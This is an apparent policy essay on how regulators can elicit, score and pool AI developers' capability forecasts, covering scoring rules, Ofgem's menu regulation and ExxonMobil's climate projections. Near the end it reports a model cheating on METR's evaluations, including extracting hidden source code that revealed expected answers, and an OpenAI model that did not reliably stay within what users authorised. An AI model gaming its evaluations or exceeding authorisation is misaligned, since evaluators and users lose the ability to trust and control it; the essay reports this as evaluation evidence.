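The adviser in the model speaks only once, but the AI Office will hear from the same developers every year. If a developer misleads it in 2027, the office may ignore that developer's forecast in 2028. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that a reliable history and repeated dealings can make costless messages credible. This protection is weakest when a single forecast matters a great deal. For example, a company about to sell shares might reasonably care more about the money it can raise this year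 than about whether the office trusts it the next.

The decision-maker in the model also never checks the answer. An official can often find out later whether an AI model with the forecast capability existed on the forecast date, but only if the capability's definition stays the same. OpenAI's 2025 change to its biology tier shows how a company can make this check impossible, whatever its reasons.

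The third difference is that the AI Office can fine developers for misleading it, though this is easier when they misstate facts than when they misstate probabilities. The introduction to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with one in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. Test results fit the second approach fairly well, because officials can ask to see the records. If officials treat a missing result as bad news, developers with good results will want to show them, and then those with average results will too. But a forecast is partly judgement, so the records can support it but can't prove it.

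It is also wrong to assume that the developer knows the true date or that the official knows the developer's bias, and this uncertainty makes things harder for officials. The bias may change when the company raises money or a new rule comes into force.

In experiments, senders tend to reveal more than the model predicts, while receivers may trust biased messages too much or discount them too heavily. The model is therefore most useful for showing how quickly a known conflict of interest can make a forecast less precise, and officials shouldn't use its exact boundaries to interpret a letter from OpenAI.

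### Honest mistakes

A forecast can be biased in a company's favour even if everyone who works on it is honest, because people who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to join an AI developer. Suppose researchers' estimates of when an automated AI researcher will arrive are spread evenly between 2 and 20 years from now, and only those who expect it within 8 years apply for jobs at developers. The average estimate inside the companies would be 5 years, compared with 11 in the field as a whole. Averaging more employees' estimates would not correct this bias, because all of the employees were selected in the same way.

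Equity can also influence what staff believe. If OpenAI's valuation rises from $852 billion to $1.4 trillion, its employees' shares gain about 64%, before any dilution from new shares. People with that much to gain may find evidence of fast progress more convincing. Employees who become sceptical may not feel free to say so. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which can prevent former staff from criticising the company in public.

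The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management researcher Dan Lovallo described another cause of error in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). People who take what the paper calls the inside view base their forecast on the details of their own project and how they imagine the work will go. The outside view is a forecast based on how similar projects turned out. Kahneman had once belonged to a team writing a school course on decision-making, whose members estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and that none he could think of had finished in less than seven years. His own estimate had been as optimistic as the others'. The team finished eight years later.

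AI developers are likely to take the inside view, because they know their own plans in detail. This may explain why Amodei's forecast about AI-written code and Meta's expectations for agents were both too early. The outside view is also difficult to use, because nobody knows which past technologies AI resembles.

Officials need to separate honest errors from deliberate ones because they call for different responses. The threat of fines may stop a company from deliberately distorting its forecast, but it won't correct a team's sincere overoptimism. Employees who share that overoptimism won't see anything to report to the authorities. Checking whether the company uses the same forecast for its own decisions can help officials tell the two kinds of error apart. If a developer tells officials that a capability tier is three years away but plans internally to have the safeguards ready in one,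 the error is probably at least partly deliberate.

### ExxonMobil's climate projections

The oil company ExxonMobil is a well-documented example of a business whose private forecasts were better than its public statements. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company researchers, and found 16 temperature projections, made between 1977 and 2003, in 12 of them. ExxonMobil's scientists produced 12 of the 16 projections with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic colleagues.

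They compared each projection with the temperatures that followed. A projection counted as accurate if the difference between projected and observed warming was consistent with zero, given the uncertainty in both. Ten of the 16 projections were accurate by this test, and 12 were accurate when the comparison allowed for errors in the assumed amount of carbon dioxide. When each separate graph or table was counted only once, 10 of 12 were accurate on the first test and 9 of 12 on the second. The share of accurate projections therefore ranged from 63% to 83%, depending on the method.

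On average, ExxonMobil's scientists projected warming of 0.20°C per decade. Academic and government models from a similar period projected 0.19°C, which is the same within the margin of error. Supran and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, which is 100% for a perfect match with observed temperatures and 0% for a projection no more accurate than assuming no change. ExxonMobil's projections averaged 67%, and the independent models averaged 69%. The company's scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change announced in 1995 that scientists had detected it.

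Exxon's managers knew about this work. A 1982 briefing for company use only, which circulated widely among them, included one of the better projections, with a skill score of 82%. But in 1988 an internal memo set out a public strategy of emphasising "the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". In 1999, chief executive Lee Raymond dismissed climate projections as resting on "completely unproven" models or speculation. In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, claimed the models weren't good enough for anyone to really know how the effects of carbon dioxide at 600 parts per million would differ from those at 450, although the company's 1982 projection had put the difference at 1.3°C.

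The uncertainty in the ExxonMobil scientists' projections averaged 21%, only slightly more than the 16% in independent ones, and their range excluded the possibility that humans would cause no warming. The forecasting was sound, and the fault lay in what the company told the public. Five of the 12 documents with projections were peer-reviewed papers, so officials would have learned more from reading the journals than from listening to the chief executive.

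Supran and Oreskes, who co-wrote the study, have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell their shares. The study's funders included the Rockefeller Family Fund. ExxonMobil has claimed that its critics accuse it falsely, which Supran rejects in the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew*. The advocacy and funding are reasons to read the study's account of the company's motives carefully. They matter less for the projections, because anyone can compare the published graphs with later temperatures.

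*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* drew one of its three historical lessons for AI from the energy industry. It recommended that governments trust companies' expertise but verify their claims through independent assessment. It also cautioned that AI developers' motives might differ from those of oil and tobacco companies, and noted that many developers had called for transparency and published safety frameworks.

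The comparison with ExxonMobil is also limited because officials could have learned about global warming from university and government scientists, whose projections were equally good. But nobody outside an AI developer has the test scores of its unreleased models. If a developer's researchers expected a dangerous capability within six months and its executives denied it, officials might have no other source nearly as good.

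### Warnings against a company's own interest

Many people would trust a company more when it says something that could hurt its business. US courts accept certain hearsay statements that damaged the speaker's own interests for a similar reason, since people seldom invent such things. Crawford and Sobel's model also supports this reasoning, because the messages that least suit the adviser's interests are the most precise. But the reasoning applies only if a company's warning would actually hurt its business.

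Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's next model will be dangerous, and that the developer would warn of a real danger 80% of the time. If needless warnings are expensive, the developer might issue one in only 10% of cases where there is no danger. A warning would then raise the official's estimate to about 77%. If warnings bring useful publicity, the developer might issue one in half of those cases, and a warning would raise the estimate to only about 41%.

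Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, of 12 September 2026, is a good test of how commercial interest changes a forecast. He wrote that AI systems were beginning to improve themselves across the industry. He called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, for developers to coordinate the pace of progress, and for international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

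Hosting evaluators puts a company at a real disadvantage, because they see its commercial secrets. The second and third steps would disadvantage Anthropic much less, since its competitors would have to slow down too. Anthropic might even benefit from a slowdown that kept companies in their current positions, because its models were among the strongest at the time. The Future of Life Institute had made a similar criticism of earlier statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The three companies supported a pause only if several companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None of them offered to go first or defined what would trigger a pause.

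The warnings may have been sincere despite these conditions. A company that thinks the whole industry is moving too fast may see little use in stopping while its rivals continue. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made this argument in a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

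An official could not treat each of the 1,200 signatures as a forecast of danger. The signatories gave up little by signing the statement, which did not call for a pause, and some had doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately controlling the pace would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

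Outside evidence supported Amodei's claim more than the possible cost to Anthropic did. METR's November findings suggested that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but not that it was improving itself without people. They also showed that Anthropic had not slowed down on its own.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks more expensive. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported the decision in late September 2026. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised it to do. The company gave up a major product while it was trying to raise at least $30 billion. Since a company seeking publicity could have found a cheaper way to get it, an official has good reason to believe that OpenAI took the problem seriously.

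Even so, the decision may have been in OpenAI's interest, because another serious incident after the Hugging Face break-in could have led to lawsuits, new rules or a failed share sale. An official can learn something from the decision about how an existing model behaves, but little about when OpenAI expects its next model to reach a higher tier. The decision is also too little evidence to conclude that the company is honest in general.

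Critics of AI companies reply that warnings can serve as advertising. A model sounds very powerful if its developer considers it too dangerous to release, and senior US officials recommended Mythos Preview to large banks, which is unusual for any product. But British government tests confirmed that Anthropic's warning about the model was largely correct, so good publicity is a reason to check a warning rather than dismiss it.

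Others think developers use alarm to burden their rivals with regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic pointed out that SB 53, the California law it had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a fair answer to the charge that the law protects Anthropic from start-ups, but a weaker one for large rivals, because Anthropic was already publishing a safety framework and would have had less to change than a company that wasn't.

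### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a special interest gains so much influence over a government's decisions that those decisions serve it instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that the danger is greatest when technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know much more than their regulators. All three conditions apply to advanced AI. Officials who recognise how little they know turn to the leading companies for expertise, and those companies have a stake in the outcome. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture does not require corruption, and that large technology firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage without seeking new barriers against competitors.

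For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that gave too much weight to some goals. They were less concerned about rules that keep out competitors. Fifteen said companies influence which issues officials discuss, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The study did not measure how much influence companies had. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Yew and Judge argue that companies can also use the language of AI safety to resist oversight.

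Even accurate capability forecasts could contribute to regulatory capture. An agency with few technical staff might have only the developer's forecast to rely on, and plan its work around the dangers the developer had chosen to measure. If the company sent careful estimates of when its models could help someone make a biological weapon, but none of when they could replace a call centre's staff, officials would probably spend more time on biological weapons. They might be right to do so, but the company would have made much of that decision for them.

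## Asking for, scoring and pooling forecasts

Officials who write their own questions can choose which dangers developers forecast. They can also ask every company the same questions and decide beforehand what would count as a correct answer.

### Questions that can be settled

A developer could defend almost any answer to the question "When will your models be dangerous in cyber?" "Dangerous" might mean writing a convincing scam email or shutting down a hospital's network, and the company might leave out models that it uses only internally. An official could instead ask this (invented) question in January 2027:

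> What is the probability that by 31 December 2027 your company will have a model, released or not, that can complete at least 50 of the 100 tasks in version 2 of our network-intrusion set without human help? The model may use any scaffold and up to €500 of computation per task. The AI Security Institute will run the test and decide the result. Assume that no government orders you to delay training, and tell us separately how likely you think such an order is.

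The official names the version of the test because a later one might be easier or harder. The rules on scaffolds and computation also prevent disputes, because both can greatly change a model's score. With a single threshold, a model that completes 49 tasks still counts the same as one that completes none. The official can reduce this problem by also asking about 25 and 75 tasks.

OpenAI's Astra model shows why the official has to name someone to judge the outcome and say exactly what must happen by the deadline. OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical cyber tier only on 1 September 2026, almost four weeks after its first warning. If an official had asked whether the company would declare a model Critical by 31 August, the answer would have been no. The answer would almost certainly have been yes if the question had been whether such a model would exist by then, although nobody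 could have confirmed it until the next day.

Conditions should concern events outside the developer's control. If a forecast depended on the company starting a training run by March, the company could avoid a bad score by starting in April. The official also needs the probability that the condition will hold in order to work out the overall forecast. Suppose a developer gives its model a 40% chance of passing the threshold if there is no government order, and sees a 10% chance of an order. The overall probability is then between 36%, if the model would certainly not pass under an order, and 46%, if it certainly would.

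Some dangers, such as loss of human control over a model, have no agreed test. In these cases, an official could name three experts and ask the developer how likely it is that at least two of them will judge that a described event has happened. The developer would be forecasting the experts' opinions as well as the event, but the experts could at least settle the question.

### More than one date

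Two developers might both say they expect to pass the threshold in 18 months, but they could give very different answers if the official asks for the probability of passing it by each of several dates.

| | Within 6 months | Within 12 months | Within 18 months | Within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 20% | 35% | 50% | 60% |
| Developer B | 1% | 5% | 50% | 90% |

An official who prepares when the chance of passing the threshold within a year is above 10%, as in the payment-system example, should start now because developer A puts the chance above that. With only developer B's forecast, the official could wait, but not for long, because B sees a 45% chance of passing the threshold between months 12 and 18. Developer A also sees a 40% chance that passing it will take more than two years, so the official should favour preparations that will still be useful then.

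Each column is a separate yes-or-no question, so the official can grade the first answers after six months. If the company had given only a single date 18 months away, the official would have to wait at least until the model passed the threshold or the date went by, and would not know how confident the company had been.

### How the Brier score rewards honesty

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score, which is widely used, is

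(r − x)²

where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) subtracts the result from 1 so that higher scores are better, which leaves the incentives unchanged.

If a developer believes that the probability is q, it expects a score of

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

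The developer's report affects the term (r − q)², which is zero only when it reports its true belief. The other term, q(1 − q), depends only on how uncertain the developer is about the event. A developer that believes the event has a 30% chance expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 30% and 0.30 if it reports 60%.

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can do no better than report what they believe. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that a rule is strictly proper if honesty is the only way to get the best expected score, as it is with the Brier score. Some rules that look just as reasonable are not proper. Suppose an official scored forecasts by the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), with lower scores being better. A developer who believed the event had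 a 30% chance would expect a score of 0.42 for reporting 30% and 0.30 for reporting 0%, so it would do best by claiming that the event was impossible.

Officials can also score date ranges, which the EU's Code allows developers to give, but only if they fix the probability that the range should contain the true date. For an 80% range, a standard rule gives one point for each month of width and ten more for each month by which the range misses, and lower scores are again better. A developer that answers "6 to 30 months" scores 24 if the model arrives in that period and 44 if it arrives in month 4. A narrower answer of "12 to 18 months" would score 6 if the model arrives in that period and 86 if it arrives in month 4. The developer gets the best expected score by choosing limits that leave a 10% chance of the model arriving before the range and a 10% chance of it arriving after.

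Officials can learn little about a developer's honesty from a single score, because luck has a large effect on it. Suppose a developer correctly believes that each event it is asked about has a 30% chance of happening, but always reports 40%. On average, its score will be 0.01 worse than an honest forecaster's. An official would need about 340 independent questions before that difference was twice its standard error. If the developer reported 60%, about 37 questions would be enough. Developers will reach very few new risk tiers, so officials who want a meaningful record also need to ask about many smaller matters, such as next quarter's benchmark scores.

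### When the developer has more at stake than its score

The Brier score rewards honesty only if the developer cares about nothing else. Suppose it gains k for each unit by which it raises its reported probability, where a unit is the whole scale from 0 to 100%, and pays a penalty of w times its Brier score. Leaving out the terms it cannot change, its payoff is

kr − w(r − q)²

The gain grows in proportion to the exaggeration and the penalty with its square, so a small exaggeration always pays. The developer stops when one more step would cost as much as it gained, at

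r = q + k/(2w)

With q at 0.3, k at 0.2 and w at 1, the best report is 0.4. Raising the penalty weight w to 10 would lower it to 0.31. If the developer wanted to seem less capable, k would be negative and the best report would be below the developer's true belief. An official who knew both k and w could correct for the difference, but k may change with every funding round.

The penalty would have to be very large to outweigh the sums at stake in AI. If each percentage point added to a public forecast raised OpenAI's reported target valuation of $1.4 trillion by 0.01%, a point would be worth $140 million and k would be $14 billion. To limit the exaggeration to five points, w would have to be $140 billion, which OpenAI would owe if it gave 0% to something that then happened. The AI Act's maximum fine for misleading information would be only about $2 billion at OpenAI's reported revenue.

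Officials can reduce k more easily than they can raise w. If they keep a forecast confidential, the developer can't use it to impress investors. Confidentiality does not help when the developer wants to influence the officials' own decisions.

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studied this case with the example of a mayor who must choose between holding a ceremony in a park and renting a banquet hall. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and would like the mayor to expect rain. Boutilier shows that the mayor can restore honesty by adding a payment that cancels the forecaster's stake in the decision and then scoring the forecast in the usual way. The forecaster does not need to know the mayor's decision rule in advance, provided she can check the decision afterwards. But the mayor cannot guarantee an honest forecast without knowing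 exactly how much the forecaster stands to gain.

Suppose an official will demand extra safeguards if a developer reports a probability of 10% or more. The official thinks the safeguards will cost the company €5m and offers to pay that sum, but they will really cost €8m. The developer can save €3m by reporting just under 10%. If w is €100m, it will do so whenever its true belief is between 10% and about 27%, because the penalty for a 17-point understatement is only about €3m. If w is €1bn, it will do so only up to about 15%. Boutilier suggests making the scoring rule steepest around the probability at which the decision changes, where a small lie matters most. Even so, few governments would be willing to compensate AI companies for the cost of regulating them.

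### Pooling several forecasts

An official who puts the same question to five developers has to combine their answers. Suppose they forecast 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 80%. The median is the middle forecast, and the mean is the sum divided by five. For the geometric mean of odds, the official converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability.

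| Aggregate forecast | Highest forecast is 80% | Highest forecast is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 30% | 30% |
| Mean | 38% | 41% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 35% | 43% |

The odds-based figure moves most because 80% is odds of 4 to 1 and 95% is odds of 19 to 1. If the highest forecaster went to 99%, the odds-based figure would rise to 51% and the mean to only 42%. This sensitivity is useful when an extreme forecast reflects excellent evidence, but it also gives a lot of influence to a company with a commercial motive. The median is safer for publication because a company already above it cannot raise it by exaggerating further. The official should still ask the company that forecast 80% for its reasons, since it may have seen test results that the others have not.

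The official also has to check that the developers answered the same question. The calculation above makes sense if all five forecast whether any company will pass the threshold. If each developer forecast only whether its own model will pass, the official probably wants to know the chance that at least one model will. That chance is about 95% if the outcomes are independent, since the chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5%. If progress at the companies is closely linked, it could be as low as 80%, the highest single forecast. The median forecast, 30%, would be too low in either case.

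#### Shared evidence and shared errors

Even an average of honest forecasts can be too cautious. Suppose two developers both start at 50%, and each runs a separate test that raises its own estimate to 70%. Each result multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who saw both would estimate about 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 70%. If both developers had seen the same test result, 70% would be correct.

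Forecasters can correct for this by pushing an average further towards 0 or 100%, which they call extremizing. How far to push depends on how much evidence the contributors share. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), forecasts from close collaborators need little extremizing and those from widely different sources need a lot. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) notes that teams of superforecasters often need almost none, because each member's forecast already uses nearly all the team's information. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) adds that a small push is more likely to improve an average than to harm it.

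AI developers fall between these cases. Each has separate evidence in its unreleased test scores, but they all study the same scaling laws and public benchmarks and recruit from the same group of optimistic researchers. Extremizing also assumes that each forecast is an honest, well-calibrated summary of what the forecaster knows. If commercial interest had raised the average from 55% to 65%, extremizing would increase the error.

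Pooling cannot remove an error that all the developers share. If they all predict progress too early, their median forecast will be too early as well. Even partly shared errors greatly reduce the benefit of pooling. Averaging five equally accurate forecasts with independent errors cuts the typical error by about 55%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging cuts it by only about 18%, and adding any number of similar companies could not bring the reduction above 23%. Academics and security agencies make different mistakes, so adding their forecasts may improve the pool more than adding a sixth developer's would.

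#### Anonymity among a handful of companies

Anonymous answers, as proposed for the EU's twice-yearly questions, might make developers more candid, but rivals can sometimes work out one company's forecast even in a pool of five. Suppose the published mean of the five forecasts rises from 38% to 41% soon after one company finishes training a large model. If its four rivals share their forecasts with each other and none has changed, they can work out that the total rose by 15 points because the company went from 80% to 95%. The published median would not have changed.

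Written explanations are even easier to trace to a company than the forecasts themselves, because each company has its own names for tests and risk tiers. Complete anonymity would also prevent officials from building a record of each company's accuracy. An independent body could keep the names, score each company privately and publish only the median forecast after a delay. It would still have to leave out questions that only one or two companies could plausibly answer.

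### Paying for honest forecasts: Ofgem's menu

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, has tried paying companies to forecast honestly. It limits how much gas and electricity network companies can earn, based partly on their own forecasts of what they will need to spend. A company that exaggerates may get a larger allowance and keep some of the money it does not spend.

Ofgem responded in 2004 by introducing a form of menu regulation. Oxera's *Menu regulation* traces the idea to the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole. The regulator offers companies a choice of contracts. A company that can easily cut its costs prefers a fixed budget, because it keeps what it saves, while one that can't prefers a contract that covers more of its spending. The regulator therefore learns something about each company's costs from the contract that company chooses.

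Under Ofgem's version, the Information Quality Incentive (IQI), a company chose its contract by submitting a forecast. Ofgem compared this with its own estimate of efficient costs, which it set at 100. The forecast determined the company's allowance, its share of any underspend or overspend, and an upfront payment or charge. The company's reward was

share × (allowance − actual spending) + upfront payment

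The table reproduces part of the matrix for transmission networks from Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018). Amounts are in £m per £100m of Ofgem's estimate.

| | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 130 | Forecast 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's share | 50% | 48% | 45% | 43% | 40% |
| Allowance | 100.00 | 102.50 | 105.00 | 107.50 | 110.00 |
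| Upfront payment | 2.50 | 1.19 | −0.25 | −1.81 | −3.50 |
| Reward if it spends 100 | 2.50 | 2.38 | 2.00 | 1.38 | 0.50 |
| Reward if it spends 110 | −2.50 | −2.38 | −2.50 | −2.88 | −3.50 |
| Reward if it spends 120 | −7.50 | −7.13 | −7.00 | −7.13 | −7.50 |
| Reward if it spends 130 | −12.50 | −11.88 | −11.50 | −11.38 | −11.50 |
| Reward if it spends 140 | −17.50 | −16.63 | −16.00 | −15.63 | −15.50 |

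A company that expects to spend 120 does best by forecasting 120, which costs it 7.00. If it forecast 140, the larger allowance and smaller share would reduce its overspending loss from 6.75 to 4.00, but the upfront charge would rise from 0.25 to 3.50, leaving it 0.50 worse off. In every row, an accurate forecast earns the best reward. The company also gains by spending less once it has made its forecast, so the scheme did not reward waste.

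The upfront payment made honest forecasts more profitable than inflated ones. *British Gas Trading Limited*, a ruling by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, shows this for a later matrix. Without the payment, a company that expected to spend 100 would have earned 3.4 by forecasting 130 and nothing by forecasting 100. With the payment, it earned 1.7 for forecasting 100 and lost 0.6 for forecasting 130.

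#### How the menu performed

Companies continued to forecast high spending. Ofgem found that forecasts in some groups were more than 20% above what the companies were on course to spend, although it accepted that genuine savings could explain part of the gap. Many of the companies had also submitted plans well above Ofgem's own estimates.

The penalty for exaggeration was small. As with the Brier score, it grew with the square of the error, so an error of 10 in the transmission matrix cost about 0.12. Under the gas distribution matrix, a company that forecast £105m and spent £85m would have earned £12.1m, compared with £12.4m if its forecast had been accurate. Ofgem considered a stronger version that would have raised the cost of this error from £0.3m to £2m.

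Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) explains why it decided to drop the IQI. The IQI was complex and companies often misunderstood it. More importantly, the scheme assumed that Ofgem's estimate was independent of the companies' forecasts, which was not true in these industries. Under the transmission matrix, the gain from influencing the estimate could far exceed the penalty for exaggerating. A company that expected to spend £100m but forecast £110m would increase its reward from £2.5m to about £4.0m if its forecast raised Ofgem's estimate by just £3m.

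Ofgem had also changed the rules after seeing the forecasts. In a review of electricity distribution, it made late cuts to its cost estimates that would have left the remaining companies with no upfront rewards. It then raised the break-even forecast from 100 to 102.9, which cost consumers about £290m. British Gas appealed, arguing that a reward could not improve plans that companies had already submitted. The competition authority agreed on that point, but accepted that some adjustment was justified to keep Ofgem's promises credible in later reviews.

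Under the replacement, companies keep a larger share of savings on costs that Ofgem can estimate independently. Ofgem's working assumption was 50% for these costs and 15% for the rest. It also planned to charge companies 10% of any poorly justified costs that it removed from their forecasts. Companies still ask for more than Ofgem allows. In the latest review, Ofgem allowed 85% of the baseline spending companies requested, almost the same as the 84% in the previous one, although six of the eight companies received a reward for their plans (Oxera, 2025).

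#### What would not work for AI

The AI Office has no independent estimate of when a developer will reach a tier, so it lacks a benchmark like the one Ofgem sets at 100. Much of the evidence for such an estimate would come from the developers, so they could influence the benchmark as well as the forecast. Ofgem can also add rewards to a company's regulated revenue, whereas the AI Office does not set developers' prices.

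Ofgem also wanted companies to spend less than they had forecast, because lower spending reduces customers' bills. A similar reward for reaching an AI tier earlier than forecast would encourage developers to hurry towards a dangerous capability.

An official could still offer a choice of duties instead of money. Suppose a developer can either install extra safeguards now for €10m, or skip them and accept a product delay costing €100m if it reaches the tier within a year. It should skip the safeguards only if it thinks the chance of reaching the tier is below 10%. The official could then infer from its choice whether its forecast is above or below 10%, without anyone scoring the forecast. But a developer that skipped the safeguards would have an incentive to avoid discovering that it had reached the tier, because the discovery would cost it €100m.

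### A forecaster that controls the outcome

Most scoring rules assume that forecasters cannot influence the event they are forecasting, as weather forecasters cannot influence the rain. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces the explicit assumption to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, which required that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event. An AI developer can influence the events it forecasts, because it decides when to train a model, when to test it, how hard to try for a high score and, often, when to declare that the model has reached a tier.

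Suppose a developer has forecast a 30% chance of reaching a tier by 30 June. Its Brier score will be 0.49 if it reaches the tier and 0.09 if it does not. If the question depends on the developer's own declaration, the developer can guarantee the better score by postponing the decisive test until July. A developer that had forecast 70% might instead rush to reach the tier in time. If a developer can fully control the outcome, it can forecast 0% or 100%, make the forecast come true and get a perfect score. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that strictly proper scoring rules can fail to deter this kind of manipulation, and proposes a class of rules that does deter it in a model that includes audits.

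In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) looked for scoring rules that never reward a forecaster for doing harm. They found that, in the worst case, the amount the payer must overpay under such rules grows roughly in proportion to the number of forecasters.

A forecast can also change the outcome without any dishonest intent. For example, a company that announces a target may assign more staff to it. Suppose the chance of success is 10% plus 0.6 times the probability the company announces. A forecast of 25% would be accurate, because it would make the true chance 25%, and its expected Brier score would be about 0.19. If the company announced 0%, the true chance would be 10% and the expected score 0.10. The company would therefore get a better Brier score, on average, by announcing a forecast it knew to be false.

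Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that when a forecast can influence the outcome it predicts, the best-scoring forecast is generally not the honest one. For yes-or-no questions, they find scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the honest one, provided the forecast's influence on the outcome is limited. They also prove that no rule can do this for predictions with more than two outcomes. Officials therefore can't get the same assurance if they ask for a probability for each of several date ranges, which would be more informative than a yes-or-no forecast.

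Officials can also make a forecast look wrong by acting on it. If a developer warns of a 70% chance that a model will gain a capability and the government delays the training run, the capability may not arrive and the warning will look like a false alarm. Boeken and colleagues give a similar example in which a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads to social distancing, which prevents those cases. They recommend asking for a separate forecast for each possible response. An official could ask how likely the capability is with a six-month delay and how likely it is without one.

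Separate forecasts make an accurate answer possible, but Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring still doesn't guarantee an honest one. One reason is that the official sees only what happens after the chosen response. A developer that opposed a delay could claim that it would make matters worse, and if this persuaded the official not to order one, nobody could test the claim. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that scoring several forecasters against one another removes the incentive to steer the decision towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Joint scoring would not remove a commercial interest the developers share, such as avoiding the delay.

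Fixing test dates in advance is the most practical protection against a developer's control over its own tests. The official could require a test every three months and ask the developer to keep a copy of each major model so that someone can test it later. The official could also score a missing result as whichever outcome is worse for the developer. A developer that had forecast either 30% or 70% would then get 0.49 if it skipped the test. But a developer could still run the test on time with a poor scaffold and report that its model had failed.

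## Checking a developer's forecast against outside evidence

Officials can guard against weak testing by having someone other than the developer test the model. They can also send evaluators into the company, ask outsiders for a second forecast, measure data centres and listen to employees who disagree.

### Testing the current model

Every forecast of the next model starts from what the current one can do. If a developer understates the current model's capabilities, its forecast dates will probably be too late. Government testers can check those capabilities, but they may need a version with weakened safeguards. With ordinary safeguards, testers may see only that a model refuses to attack a network, not whether it could. SecureWorld reports that developers sometimes provide models with weakened safeguards under CAISI's voluntary agreements.

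Anyone can test a model after its release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since 2023, and METR wrote three of them, all on Chinese models, without the developer's involvement. But by the time a model is released, its developer may already have a better one.

Even with early access, outside evaluators may not be able to determine what a model can do. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR (2026) access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon but detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave details of the expected answer.

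The table shows how much the result depends on the treatment of cheating. The last column projects each value forward to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, using METR's middle doubling time of 131 days.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Time until 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | About 17 months |
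| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | About 5 months |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Already passed |

METR did not consider any of these values robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with solving tasks that it cheated on. For a forecast about hacking, some of the cheating is useful evidence, since the model exploited weaknesses in the test software.

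METR concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This was a reasonable way to judge the model's current risk, but it gives an official little independent evidence about a forecast, because the scores came from OpenAI and the developer may have based its forecast on the same trend.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR did not change any conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An official would do better to get the full results confidentially than to rely on the published version.

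### Evaluators inside the company

Testers who have only the finished model can't see training plans. An evaluator inside the company could compare the forecast sent to officials with the one used to plan spending. METR's access at Anthropic in 2026 included forecasts of a future model's results, which shows that this is feasible.

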